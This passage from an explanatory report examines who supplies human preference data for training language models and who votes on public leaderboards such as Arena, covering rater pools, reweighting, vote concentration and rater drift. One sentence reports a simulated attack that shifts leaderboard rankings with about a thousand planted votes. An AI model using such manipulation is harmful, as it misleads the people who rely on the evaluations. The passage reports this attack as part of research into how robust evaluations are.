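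Selection does much less harm where the groups agree. If group B chose answer 1 in 75% of comparisons instead of 30%, the skewed pool would favour it 76% of the time and the population 77.5%. Whether trained on the pool's choices or the population's, the model would give answer 1 almost every time. Such agreement may partly explain why InstructGPT pleased people who had not helped to train it. A real reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once, and what it learns from one affects how it scores others, so real results are unlikely to match these figures exactly. The risk is greatest for questions that divide people and that the pool's members answer differently from everyone else.

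### What companies disclose now

The documented pools of raters belong to older models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten questions to examine the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering releases up to August 2025. Most of the useful detail came from the early papers. For OpenAI's models after InstructGPT, Chalkidis found nothing on how the company hired, selected or prepared the people who labelled data for GPT-4 and its successors.

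For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said it used several data work platforms that engaged and managed the workers. Google said it considered gender, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, but didn't specify whether these included preference labels. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described testing workers on grammar, reading comprehension and how they handled sensitive topics. Those tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Meta didn't report how many raters it used or what their backgrounds were. Chalkidis found no account of who rated answers for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen.

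The same early papers are still the main examples in 2026. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what raters are for, takes its cases of human labelling at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind from work published between 2019 and 2022. Current rater pools could be much broader or much narrower than the early ones, and outsiders have little basis for saying which.

### Two datasets with wider pools

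Researchers have also published preference data from more deliberately varied groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of the South African example, presents 8,011 live conversations. Its participants include samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person's ratings are linked to a profile of their background and stated preferences, so researchers can check whether a pattern comes from one kind of participant. The conversations focus on values and controversies, where the PRISM team expected people to disagree. The team used three case studies of the data to argue that developers should think carefully about which people provide which feedback.

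Community Alignment, from Meta, is larger and less dependent on English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in 2025). They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Everyone went through training and attention tests, and human reviewers audited the raters' written explanations of their choices.

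A labelling platform reaches only people who sign up for such work, so Zhang and colleagues also built subsets, covering 2,215 people, that balance age, gender and ethnicity within each country. They avoid calling these subsets representative. They use that word for a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, whom the polling company YouGov matched to the national population on education and region as well.

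They compare the two datasets with the one that Anthropic released from its 2022 project:

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The figure of 115 raters for Anthropic is probably too low, because it equals the number of ordinary workers who answered the company's survey and so seems to leave out the select workers. PRISM recruited in 75 countries but still collected 99% of its comparisons in English, which excludes people who can't hold a conversation in the language.

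Neither of the newer datasets appears to depend on a handful of people as Anthropic's did. Raters made an average of 18 comparisons each in PRISM and 65 in Community Alignment, each slightly below the dataset's median. If a small group had done most of the work, the average would usually be well above the median.

The other main advance in Community Alignment is overlap between raters. When only one person judges each prompt, two raters who seem to have different tastes may simply have seen different questions. With ten or more people judging the same answers, researchers can see directly how much raters disagree. PRISM can't show this, although its profiles give more detail about each rater.

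The YouGov survey found that language models' answers covered a narrower range of values than people preferred, a problem that better recruitment would not solve. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. Researchers had prepared three of the answers, two leaning towards opposite values and one balanced. The main contrasts were between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and an emphasis on economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of participants' scores.

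Raters usually choose between answers that models have written, which limits the preferences they can express. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, but they can't choose one if every answer is secular. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four ordinary model answers contained none that leaned traditional, or none that leaned towards security. Even a pool of raters that matched the census would produce narrow data when choosing from such sets.

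To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then trained models towards each of the four kinds of value. With ordinary answers, including the original PRISM answers from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions at a rate close to chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70 to 90% of the time.

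A language model, GPT-4o, both supplied the preferences in that experiment and judged the results, so the win rates don't measure how satisfied people would be. GPT-4o matched hand-made labels 86% of the time on one contrast and 78% on the other. The results still show that a model learns little from consistent preferences when the answers barely differ, which should also be true when the judges are human. Community Alignment uses the varied answers for this reason.

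### Whether raters need to be representative

A pool of raters is biased only relative to a target population, and companies rarely say which population they are targeting. Coyne distinguishes three jobs raters might be doing, each with a different target population.

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. The target population is then the designers, and Coyne considers worries about representativeness "simply misplaced". In the main example, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They suspect, for instance, that their instruction to reward humility about uncertain facts helped make the model hedge too much.

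This approach is defensible because a company is entitled to decide whether its product sounds cheerful or formal, and it remains clearly responsible for the result. But a small group of designers then sets the standard for everyone who uses the model, which Coyne accepts can be elitist and paternalistic.

The evidence model treats raters as sources of information. For a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct, someone with relevant knowledge is a better source than a random sample of the public. Variety among raters can still help, because people in different situations notice different harms. If the question is what a community finds offensive, raters are more like poll respondents, so a representative pool is the natural choice.

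According to Coyne, the researchers on Anthropic's 2022 project largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping for the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne points out that they also discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which mixed their own judgment with the workers'. A bigger problem seems to be that about 20 people supplied most of the data, because the wisdom of the crowd depends on many people judging independently so that their errors cancel out.

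On the authority model, people deserve a say because the decision affects them, whether or not they have special knowledge. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature". The raters would need to be a random or representative group, and the company would have to agree to follow their decisions. Coyne recommends this model for political controversies, such as whether an AI model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer.

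None of the documented company pools meets that standard, because the companies chose the raters, could drop them and wrote their instructions. Even jury learning, one of Coyne's academic examples, falls short. It models each rater's judgments separately, but the developer decides which groups sit on the simulated jury and in what proportions.

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can produce a model that underrepresents minority preferences. In the two-group example, such a pool produces a model that gives answer 1 in 88% of cases, although 45% of the population's choices favour answer 2. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no single model can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest training models that can adapt to different groups, or giving minority raters more weight when the text particularly affects their group.

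The choice between these models changes how to read the earlier figures. Agreement of 63% was a poor result if Anthropic's workers were supposed to reproduce the researchers' judgments, but if they were supposed to reveal what other people think, some of the disagreement was what the company was paying to find out. An unrepresentative pool of raters undermines any claim that a product reflects what people in general prefer, though it is not a fault if the product openly follows its maker's standards. Coyne warns that a company could screen raters for agreement with its own staff, present the outcome as the public's view, and so appear not to be responsible for it.

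Coyne's remedy is to recruit different raters for each kind of question. People who share the company's taste would judge style, experts would judge facts, and a representative sample would judge offensiveness and political disputes. That would cost more than running one pool for everything, and someone would still have to decide which group prevails when an answer is accurate but the representative sample finds it offensive.

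## Who votes when models are compared in public

Companies choose the people who label their training data, but anyone with a web browser can vote on Arena. Voters decide whether to visit, what to ask and how often to vote, so they may differ from people who never use the site. Arena says its users include AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but gives no numbers for any group.

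### How unevenly people vote

The most detailed public record of these voters is the log that Chen and colleagues used to study whether people's standards change. It links 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024 to 491,867 identifiers, which the site derived from voters' network addresses, so researchers can count the votes from each address. Each entry gives the language of the prompt and some tags for its difficulty, but not the voter's age, country or occupation.

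Most people vote only a few times. The 1.26 million votes between models that did not change during the period average 3.2 per identifier. The most active 1% of identifiers, roughly 4,000, cast 22% of these votes, or about 70 each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else. Arena's votes are still spread far more widely than Anthropic's early training data, most of which came from about 20 people.

The busiest voters could still matter as a group. If, hypothetically, they chose model A over model B 60% of the time and everyone else was evenly split, A would win 52.2% of the votes, which would put it 15 points ahead on Arena's scale. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points, the model in tenth place had 1501, and only two points separated seventh place from tenth. Chen and colleagues measured how much the busiest voters voted,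 but not whether they favoured different models from other voters.

Network addresses, like browser fingerprints, identify people imperfectly. An office that shares one address can be counted as a single voter, and someone who votes from home and from work can be counted as two, so the true concentration could be higher or lower than 22%.

More recent figures are based on sessions instead of addresses. In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models take over, and if the visitor picked a winner, both continue from the winning answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that about 70% of votes from April to July 2025 were the first in their session. The longest session had 118 votes.

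LMArena used only first votes when it described the languages and topics of these newer conversations, to avoid over-representing individual sessions. The leaderboard counts all votes, and including the later ones lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Persistent voters may not have different tastes, however, because at least part of the change seems to come from the earlier text passed on to the new models. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model.

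Voters also write the prompts used to compare the models. In the same data, slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, about a quarter involved coding, and 37% met LMArena's definition of a hard prompt. A model that writes excellent code but clumsy letters would probably do better with these voters than with people who mostly need help with letters.

### What Arena corrects for

Arena's more recent corrections still don't adjust for the mix of voters. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy since April, the site gives new and leading models extra appearances and reweights the votes to compensate. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source code behind the rankings, describes reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Neither document mentions weighting votes by who cast them.

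Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site also began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, whose votes it considers arbitrary. In January 2026 it applied its other checks more consistently, including one for conversations that reveal a model's identity, and the rankings barely changed. These filters should reduce noise, but the changelog does not define an anomalous pattern, and a filter for unusual votes could also remove those of sincere voters with unusual tastes. Companies that screen their raters for agreement run the same risk.

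Arena did more to alter who votes in May 2026, when it began counting votes from direct chats. Many visitors come to chat with one model, and since March Arena has turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. This adds voters who did not set out to judge models, but they can skip the vote, and they are all still Arena visitors. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

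Arena found two biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier part of the chat came from the same company. The fitting procedure adds a term for each bias and estimates its size from the votes, which keeps the bias out of the models' scores. A similar term could represent a voter's age group, but only if the site knew the voter's age.

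More votes make Arena's leaderboard more precise, but extra votes from the most eager visitors make the crowd of voters less representative. Arena nevertheless tells visitors in its FAQ, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes."

The choice of which results to publish can also distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena's current policy still lets developers test several versions, but it marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its public release.

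### Reweighting the crowd

Pollsters have a standard way to correct an unbalanced sample, called post-stratification. They sort respondents into groups, measure each group's answers separately, and weight the results by each group's share of the population.

Suppose 10,000 people each vote once between models A and B, and most of them are young:

| Age | Share of votes | Share of population | Weight of each vote | Chooses A |
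|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 58% |
| 35–54 | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 50% |
| 55 and over | 10% | 35% | 3.50 | 40% |

In the raw count, A wins 0.70 × 58% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.10 × 40%, or 54.6%. With the population's shares, A wins 0.30 × 58% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.35 × 40%, or 48.9%, so B is ahead. On Arena's scale, A goes from 32 points ahead to 8 points behind. This 40-point swing is larger than the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

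The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it leans heavily on the 1,000 oldest voters. Each of their votes counts about eight times as much as a young person's. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

10,000² / (7,000 × 0.43² + 2,000 × 1.75² + 1,000 × 3.50²) ≈ 5,086

The calculation uses the unrounded weight for the youngest group, 3/7. The weighted votes are about as informative as 5,086 votes from a balanced sample, and weighting increases the margin of error from about 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Weighting is still worthwhile here because the raw figure was off by 5.7 points.

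Post-stratification assumes that the voters in each group resemble the rest of that group. A 60-year-old who compares AI models for fun may have little in common with most 60-year-olds. If people over 55 in general would choose A only 30% of the time, the true figure for the population is 45.4%, and the weighted estimate of 48.9% is still too high. No one could detect this error from the votes alone. Weighting can even increase the error, because it multiplies the influence of the few members of a group who voted.

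Two groups of voters can also appear to have different tastes only because they ask the models different kinds of questions. The young voters may prefer A because they ask about code, where A is strong, but agree with older voters about recipes. Reweighting by age would then change the mix of questions as well as the mix of people, and the new mix of questions might not match what the population asks.

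### A ranking from a recruited panel

HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the recruitment platform Prolific, applies this kind of weighting to AI models. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They defined 22 groups by country combined with age, ethnicity or politics, such as Americans aged 18 to 34 or British Conservatives. Each group has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

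Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to two anonymous models at the same time. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities (task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety) and overall. They earned £9 an hour. The researchers used a language model to detect careless messages and removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

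The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. It allows for ties, and it lets each group of people adjust each model's score. The advantage of model A over model B for a particular person is

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB) / √3

where θ is a model's general score and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the person's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three combined on the same scale as one. The chances of each result are then

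P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators and ν sets how common ties are. With η at 0.2 and ν at 0.22, for example, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36%, and 10% are ties. Ten percent is also the share of ties that Petrova and colleagues observed for the overall winner. For trust and safety it was 65%, which suggests that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to prefer one model on that score.

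The statistical model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates all the groups together and pulls their adjustments towards zero unless the data justify a larger difference. This stops a few odd results in one group from changing the estimates dramatically. The last step is post-stratification again. The researchers average the adjustments, weighted by census shares, and add the result to each AI model's general score.

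Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The order below it depended on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. The most striking example is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55, so a mostly young group of voters would have ranked it higher than a group with a balanced mix of ages.

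### How far to trust HUMAINE

All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants. Their conclusion that rankings from self-selected crowds hide important differences also gives people a reason to buy from Prolific. That does not make it wrong, and they have released the data so others can check it.

Prolific's panel is self-selected too. People sign up for paid online studies, and those who do may be more comfortable with computers than others their age. Census weights can adjust for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for whatever leads someone to join. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not stratify by gender, education or income and covered only two countries.

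Chance also changes the rankings. With about 2,000 comparisons in a stratum and 28 models, each model appears in roughly 130 to 190 comparisons on average, which gives its win rate a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Pooling information across groups reduces the uncertainty, but the researchers still found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, and models that close together can swap several places by chance. Some of the 2.8 places must therefore be noise. Splitting the participants into random groups of the same size and measuring how far the ranks moved would show how much.

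Noise probably doesn't explain the whole age effect. The strata were similar in size on every axis, yet the shift by age was about twice that by ethnicity or politics. Magistral also did worse among older raters in both countries. But it is one of 28 models, and the researchers presumably chose it because the drop was so large.

The differences between age groups could reflect different tastes or different topics, since participants chose what to talk about. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare age groups on the same questions, or at least similar ones.

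Someone who was Hispanic, under 35 and a Democrat could take part once for each of those groups, and again in later batches. Petrova and colleagues gave returning participants new, randomly assigned pairs of models "to prevent learning effects". New pairs stop people from recognising a match-up, but people can still get better at the task or change their standards.

The statistical model in the appendix has no term for the individual participant. If someone who prefers long answers takes part three times, the analysis counts them as three people of the same age, ethnicity and party, which makes its margins of error too narrow. The published totals suggest that this matters little. The study collected 119,890 judgments, five per comparison, so there were 23,978 comparisons, only 2% more than the number of participants. Either few people took part again, or the participant count includes some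 people more than once.

Another simplification is that the model is additive, so it assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on preferences whatever a person's politics. The researchers checked this using tie rates and found that combinations of traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation. The largest departure from additivity was 8.5 percentage points, for ethnicity and politics in the United Kingdom. That comparison included only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. With so few, a tie rate near 10% has a standard error of about six points, so an 8.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

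Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both in HUMAINE and in a basic Bradley-Terry fit that LMArena ran on its public votes from mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3 was second in HUMAINE and Magistral Medium was close behind, but neither made Arena's top ten. The age of the voters might explain this, but so might other differences between the two. The rankings covered different sets of models, and HUMAINE required longer conversations. Its participants also asked about different things. Of their conversations, 71.5% were requests for information, most often about health, and only 2.4% were for technical help.

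HUMAINE is therefore better evidence that rankings depend on who votes than it is of the correct ranking for either country. Researchers with no commercial interest in the result should test the finding about age, preferably with fixed prompts.

### When a few votes decide first place

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies to repeat voters as it does to crowd workers who give many judgments. In this formula, m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person.

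Because some people on Arena vote far more than others, m should be the number of votes cast, on average, by the person behind a randomly chosen vote, rather than the simple average of 3.2 votes per person. About 22% of votes come from the busiest 1% of voters, who cast about 70 votes each on average, and the other 78% come from people who cast about 2.5. Weighting by these shares gives an m of about 17. The true figure is higher because some of the busiest people will have voted far more than 70 times.

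If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 16 × 0.05, or 1.8. The 1.26 million votes would carry as much information as 700,000 independent ones, and the margins of error should be a third wider. The simple average would give a design effect of only 1.11. Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for Arena. It may be small, because two votes by the same person usually concern different models, so only broad tastes, such as a preference for long answers, would make them correlate.

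Even 700,000 votes can leave the top of a ranking unsettled if the leading models are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used a shortcut.

The researchers first fitted the usual Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes. For each vote, they then estimated how much the gap between two closely ranked models would change without it. They removed the votes that did most to keep the higher-ranked model ahead, fitted the scores again and checked whether the order had reversed. They used the estimates only to choose which votes to remove and recalculated the ranking each time, so every reversal they report is real, although the method can miss some.

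Upsets influence a model's rating the most. The effect of a vote depends on the difference between the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a model with a 95% chance of winning wins, the difference is 0.05. If it loses, the difference is 0.95, so one upset cancels out 19 expected wins.

In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five. The other collections were sturdier to varying degrees:

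| Collection | Judges | Votes deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions, and experts compared the models' answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions made its ranking more robust. The questions or the models probably contributed more than the experts did, because the ranking was still far more robust than any based on public votes when a language model judged the answers instead. MT-bench also covered only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when first and second place are further apart. A fair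 test of expertise would have experts and the public judge the same answers.

The 0.003% figure describes the worst possible two votes to lose, which would almost never disappear by accident. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader never changed in any other collection. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games was also enough to change the top team. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied.

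Arena's margins of error are supposed to convey that, and they help somewhat. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by whether those margins overlapped, they had to delete 29 votes instead of two to change the set of models tied for first. That is still only 0.05% of the total, and fewer than the roughly 70 votes cast by the average voter in Arena's most active 1%.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that an attacker could change the ranking by adding about a thousand votes, because the attacker could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer.

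## How raters change as they repeat the task

Even when a rater pool keeps the same members, their judgments may change after months of practice. Suppose a contractor compares chatbot answers from January to June. By June she takes half as long over each pair, rejects answers she once accepted, and picks the shorter answer more often. She may have become better at the job, learned what the company wants, stopped reading carefully, or come to expect more of chatbots. A company would welcome some of these changes and try to prevent others, but all of them count as rater drift, and they can look alike in the data.

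### Four changes and their signs

Practice makes a rater faster, and perhaps more accurate, just because the task becomes familiar. Calibration uses feedback and revised guidelines to bring a rater's judgments closer to what the requester wants. Fatigue reduces a rater's attention, which rest should restore. A shift in standards changes what a rater accepts or prefers, even when the rater is paying attention.

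Software can record how long a rater spends on each item and how often the same label comes up several times in a row. Gold questions measure accuracy. A requester can also use hidden repeats, which are items that the rater has already judged and meets again without being told. Each kind of change should leave a different pattern:

| Change | Time per item | Gold questions | Runs of identical labels | Hidden repeats |
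|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Falls, then levels off | Same or better | Little change | Mostly the same label, with some early mistakes corrected |
| Calibration | May rise after new guidelines | Better after feedback | Little change | Labels move towards the guidelines |
| Fatigue | Falls or becomes erratic | Worse until the rater rests | Longer | Labels change in all directions |
| Shift in standards | Little change | Same on clear-cut items | Longer if one label becomes more common | Labels change mostly in one direction |

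Speed alone is a poor guide to whether a rater is practised or careless, because both kinds work quickly. Gold questions, which have known answers, can separate the two, but they usually don't detect a shift in standards. For example, a rater who has lost patience with vague answers will still pick the right name for the South African president.

Giving raters the same answers again without telling them can reveal whether they have become stricter or more lenient. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers acceptable or unacceptable, judges them again three months later, and changes 20 verdicts. If 10 changed in each direction, the rater is inconsistent but no stricter. If 18 of the 20 went from acceptable to unacceptable, the rater has almost certainly become stricter. The method works only if the rater doesn't remember the earlier verdicts.

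### When learning is part of the job

In a one-off experiment, earlier exposure to the task is usually a nuisance, as it was with the returning workers on Figure Eight. For *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) hired 78 Mechanical Turk workers to rate replies in conversations about films. To limit learning, they allowed each worker at most ten tasks per batch and at most three of the six experimental conditions.

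A company that collects preferences for months can't easily prevent learning effects, and often wouldn't want to, because some of the learning is intended. OpenAI, for example, gave its summary raters paid training. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators labelled comments on 15 news articles and received feedback "to adjust their criteria" before the real work began.

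Each correction makes a rater more useful for applying the company's guidelines but less useful for representing public opinion, so whether a company should want this depends on which it needs the rater to do.

Even learning that improves raters' judgment causes bias when they judge different models at different stages of their experience. Suppose newcomers choose a concise answer over a long one 45% of the time, and the same people choose it 55% of the time after five months. A company tests a concise model against its long-winded predecessor in January, then tests an identical copy against the same predecessor in June. The copy appears to be about 70 points better than the original on Arena's scale. If the raters had only become stricter in general, the effect would largely cancel out, because they would be stricter with both answers.

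### Experience, calendar date and date of joining

When ratings become harsher over time, the cause could be the raters' growing experience, an event that affects all raters at once (such as the release of a better model), or a difference between earlier and later recruits. These causes are hard to separate because a rater's experience is the date of the rating minus the date the rater joined.

Suppose strictness rises by a points for each month of experience and b points for each month on the calendar. Suppose also that it differs by c points for each month later that a rater joined. Three comparisons are available:

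| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The same raters, one month later | a + b |
| Newcomers in one month and newcomers in the next | b + c |
| Raters on the same date, one group with a month more experience | a − c |

If the results are 2, 0 and 2, the obvious explanation is that experience makes raters 2 points stricter a month, with b and c both zero. But the results would be the same if experience had no effect, everyone became 2 points stricter each month, and each month's recruits were 2 points more lenient than the previous month's. More data of the same kind could not rule out this second explanation. The first is still more believable, because the second needs two separate effects that cancel exactly.

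To measure the effect of experience, a company could recruit all its raters at the same time and randomly assign each to start now or in three months. This would make c zero, apart from chance, so the company could then compare the two groups on the same later date. Both groups should judge the same items, or harder prompts could be mistaken for stricter raters.

Dropout can still look like learning. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers to different standards for accepting their work. Workers kept to their usual quality whatever the standard, but those who fell below a strict one often left. The workers who stayed would therefore look better than a group of newcomers even if nobody had improved.

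### What researchers have measured

The direct measurements of change over time come from small studies or from tasks other than comparing chatbot answers. The largest study, by Hata and colleagues, found very little change across about nine million annotations from three image-related tasks that ran for three to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers. When workers checked other people's answers, their agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. They also got faster, which is more consistent with practice than with fatigue.

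These workers could take a break whenever they liked, and most of the questions had a factual answer. Their steady accuracy is therefore good evidence that repetition doesn't always make people careless, but we can't infer much from it about whether their tastes changed.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a large drop in agreement between raters in a much smaller project. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. They first practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last.

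As three students labelled tweets, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students had begun labelling without paying much attention.

Chance produces runs of about this length, however. In the final dataset, 42% of the labels were negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. If labels with those shares came in random order, the average run would be

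1 / (1 − (0.42² + 0.43² + 0.15²)) ≈ 1.6

If a later batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average run length would be 1.9 even with raters paying as much attention as before. The longer runs could therefore reflect a different mix of tweets, or raters becoming more willing to call a tweet neutral.

The students' speed doesn't explain the disagreement either. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the biggest drop came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, three batches later, after the students' speed had levelled off.

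Timing predicted agreement much better. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the longer gaps coincided with deadlines and tests at the university. But the gaps also grew as the project went on, from less than a day on average in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. The students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they may also have been working side by side and discussing the tweets. All three started together, so the effect of experience cannot be separated from that of the academic calendar.

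Raters can also change within a single sitting. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small pictures of things like cats and trucks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared the two halves of each session. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy from the first half to the second. If every worker's accuracy had stayed at the 94.9% average, chance would have produced only one or two such drops, so most were probably real.

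Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so those checks would miss half of the people whose work deteriorated most. Individual patterns also varied. One worker's accuracy was nearly perfect for 120 pictures and then fell sharply. Another's dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and recovered, while a third's improved early on and declined later. Comparing the first and second halves of a worker's answers can easily miss a short lapse or an early improvement.

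A study of academic writing comes closest to preference labelling because its question has no right answer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of "rather than" annoyed them, without knowing which papers the sentences came from. Each also judged 80 hidden repeats, 40 in each of two batches.

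On repeats, one reader gave the same label as before 76% of the time and the other 84%. The first reader changed only three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, and the second changed two to "annoying". This looks more like inconsistency than a shift in standards, although with so few changes a small shift could easily be missed.

The second reader found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. Each repeat came from the same batch as its original, so the repeats could not be used to detect a change between batches. The team had also analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, which could have changed what the readers noticed.

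The first reader's rate barely changed between the batches but rose from 11.5% overall to 17.9% in a later set. This reader reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. The second reader's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0% in the same set. Experience may therefore affect two people in opposite directions. If so, averaging their labels would hide some of the change.

### Growing used to a model's style

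No published study appears to have followed paid preference raters for months and shown them the same pairs of answers again. The record of Arena's voters comes closest, but the evidence on whether they became harsher should be discussed separately. Researchers have, however, followed regular chatbot users.

The strongest evidence comes from a month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to one version each, which participants rated out of 100 after weekday conversations.

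In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Ratings of the warm versions fell slightly with each session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by about as much. Both groups gave their ratings over the same month, so a general change in attitudes to AI is unlikely to explain why the gap narrowed.

The novelty wore off for some qualities but not for others. The warm versions were on average no more helpful than the cold ones, and this did not change over the month. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like a warm style in the long run. Preference raters might respond differently, since they choose between two answers and may see many models in a day. Still, a new user's enthusiasm for a friendly tone probably doesn't reliably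 predict how a regular user will feel about it.

Familiarity can also improve people's opinions of a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition saw their chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions.

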